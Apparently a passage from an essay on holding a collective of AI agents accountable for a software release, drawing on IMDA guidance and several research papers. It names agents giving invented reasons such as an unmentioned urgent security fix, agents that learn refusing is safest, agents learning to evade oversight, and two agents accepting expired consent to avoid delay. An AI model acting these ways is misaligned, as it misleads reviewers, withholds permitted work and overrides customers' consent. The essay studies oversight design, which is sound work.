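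IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agents and how long they take. A very low rate of refusals may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping, or that the agents are usually right. Reid and colleagues propose a more telling test, which is to plant known bad outputs in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. The company could test reasons the same way, by mixing plausible inventions, like the story about an urgent security fix that no member had mentioned, with the genuine reasons. If the release manager accepts both equally readily, the collective's answers are making her more confident without protecting her.

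Making authority depend on answers creates another risk. If developers reward agents for explanations that satisfy reviewers, the agents will get better at satisfying reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping agents' messages to one another and safety monitors' scores out of any training signal, so that agents don't learn to evade oversight. For the same reason, the release manager should base any decision to restore the collective's authority on how it votes on new cases, and use its explanations only to choose those cases.

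She should also ask about some of its refusals, because if the company questions only approvals, refusing is the easiest way for the agent to avoid trouble. Cranefield and Oren cite a finding that people who expect to have to account for themselves become more cautious and take fewer risks. They think the cause is human psychology, so rational software agents designed to reason about accountability shouldn't have the problem. But a perfectly rational agent might notice the advantage of refusing sooner than a nervous official would, and customers would then wait longer for security fixes.

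### Answers that replace human ones

A company might also let the collective answer in place of its managers, for example by forwarding the collective's apology to the customer and closing the file. IMDA's guidance leaves a little room for this because it recommends tying an agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". A company could tie A, B and C to another agent, D, and tie D to nobody, so that the chain never reaches a human. IMDA probably doesn't intend this, since it insists throughout that humans remain accountable, but the wording of its recommendation allows it.

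Tomašev and colleagues would close the gap by linking every agent's identity to a verified legal owner, including agents that other agents create. The customer could then sue that owner, but she would still lack a person who can explain the decision, because the legal owner is usually a company. Reid and colleagues provide for such a person by recommending that each agent have a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. The customer needs both, because the company can pay her and the named owner can tell her why three agents were deciding about her records.

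### Never asking

If the company treats the collective only as equipment, it may miss things that the records don't explain. In the earthquake story, the supply robot's log would show the route it took, but might not include the survey it never requested, let alone the rule that kept it from requesting one. The operator learned about the rule by asking why the robot hadn't done something else.

The release log shows that A and C accepted expired consent to avoid a delay. Perhaps the collective could have left out the customers whose consent had lapsed and released the software to everyone else on time. An engineer reading the log might never think of this, because no entry mentions it. The customer may think of it at once, since she would happily have been left out. If she asks about it and the company passes her question on, the collective might reply that it had assumed every release must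 cover all customers, an unwritten rule that the engineers could then correct.

Asking questions takes effort. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi that reaches the airport 31 minutes late. A passenger who missed an expensive flight as a result may get some compensation by pursuing the matter, but in many other cases an inquiry would not be worth it. Inquiries also lead to new rules, which accumulate. Cranefield and Oren mention universities, where academics complain of having to produce ever more paperwork for approval. The release manager could reasonably limit her questions to releases that harmed someone and a random sample of the rest.

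The sceptics may be right that models don't act for reasons. If so, questioning the collective would have used some of the company's computing time and produced text that needed checking, but the engineers' new cases would still have shown how the collective votes. Failing to question the managers would be worse for the customers. If there is time for only one interview before the company replies to the customer, the release manager should interview whoever was supposed to be reading the log.
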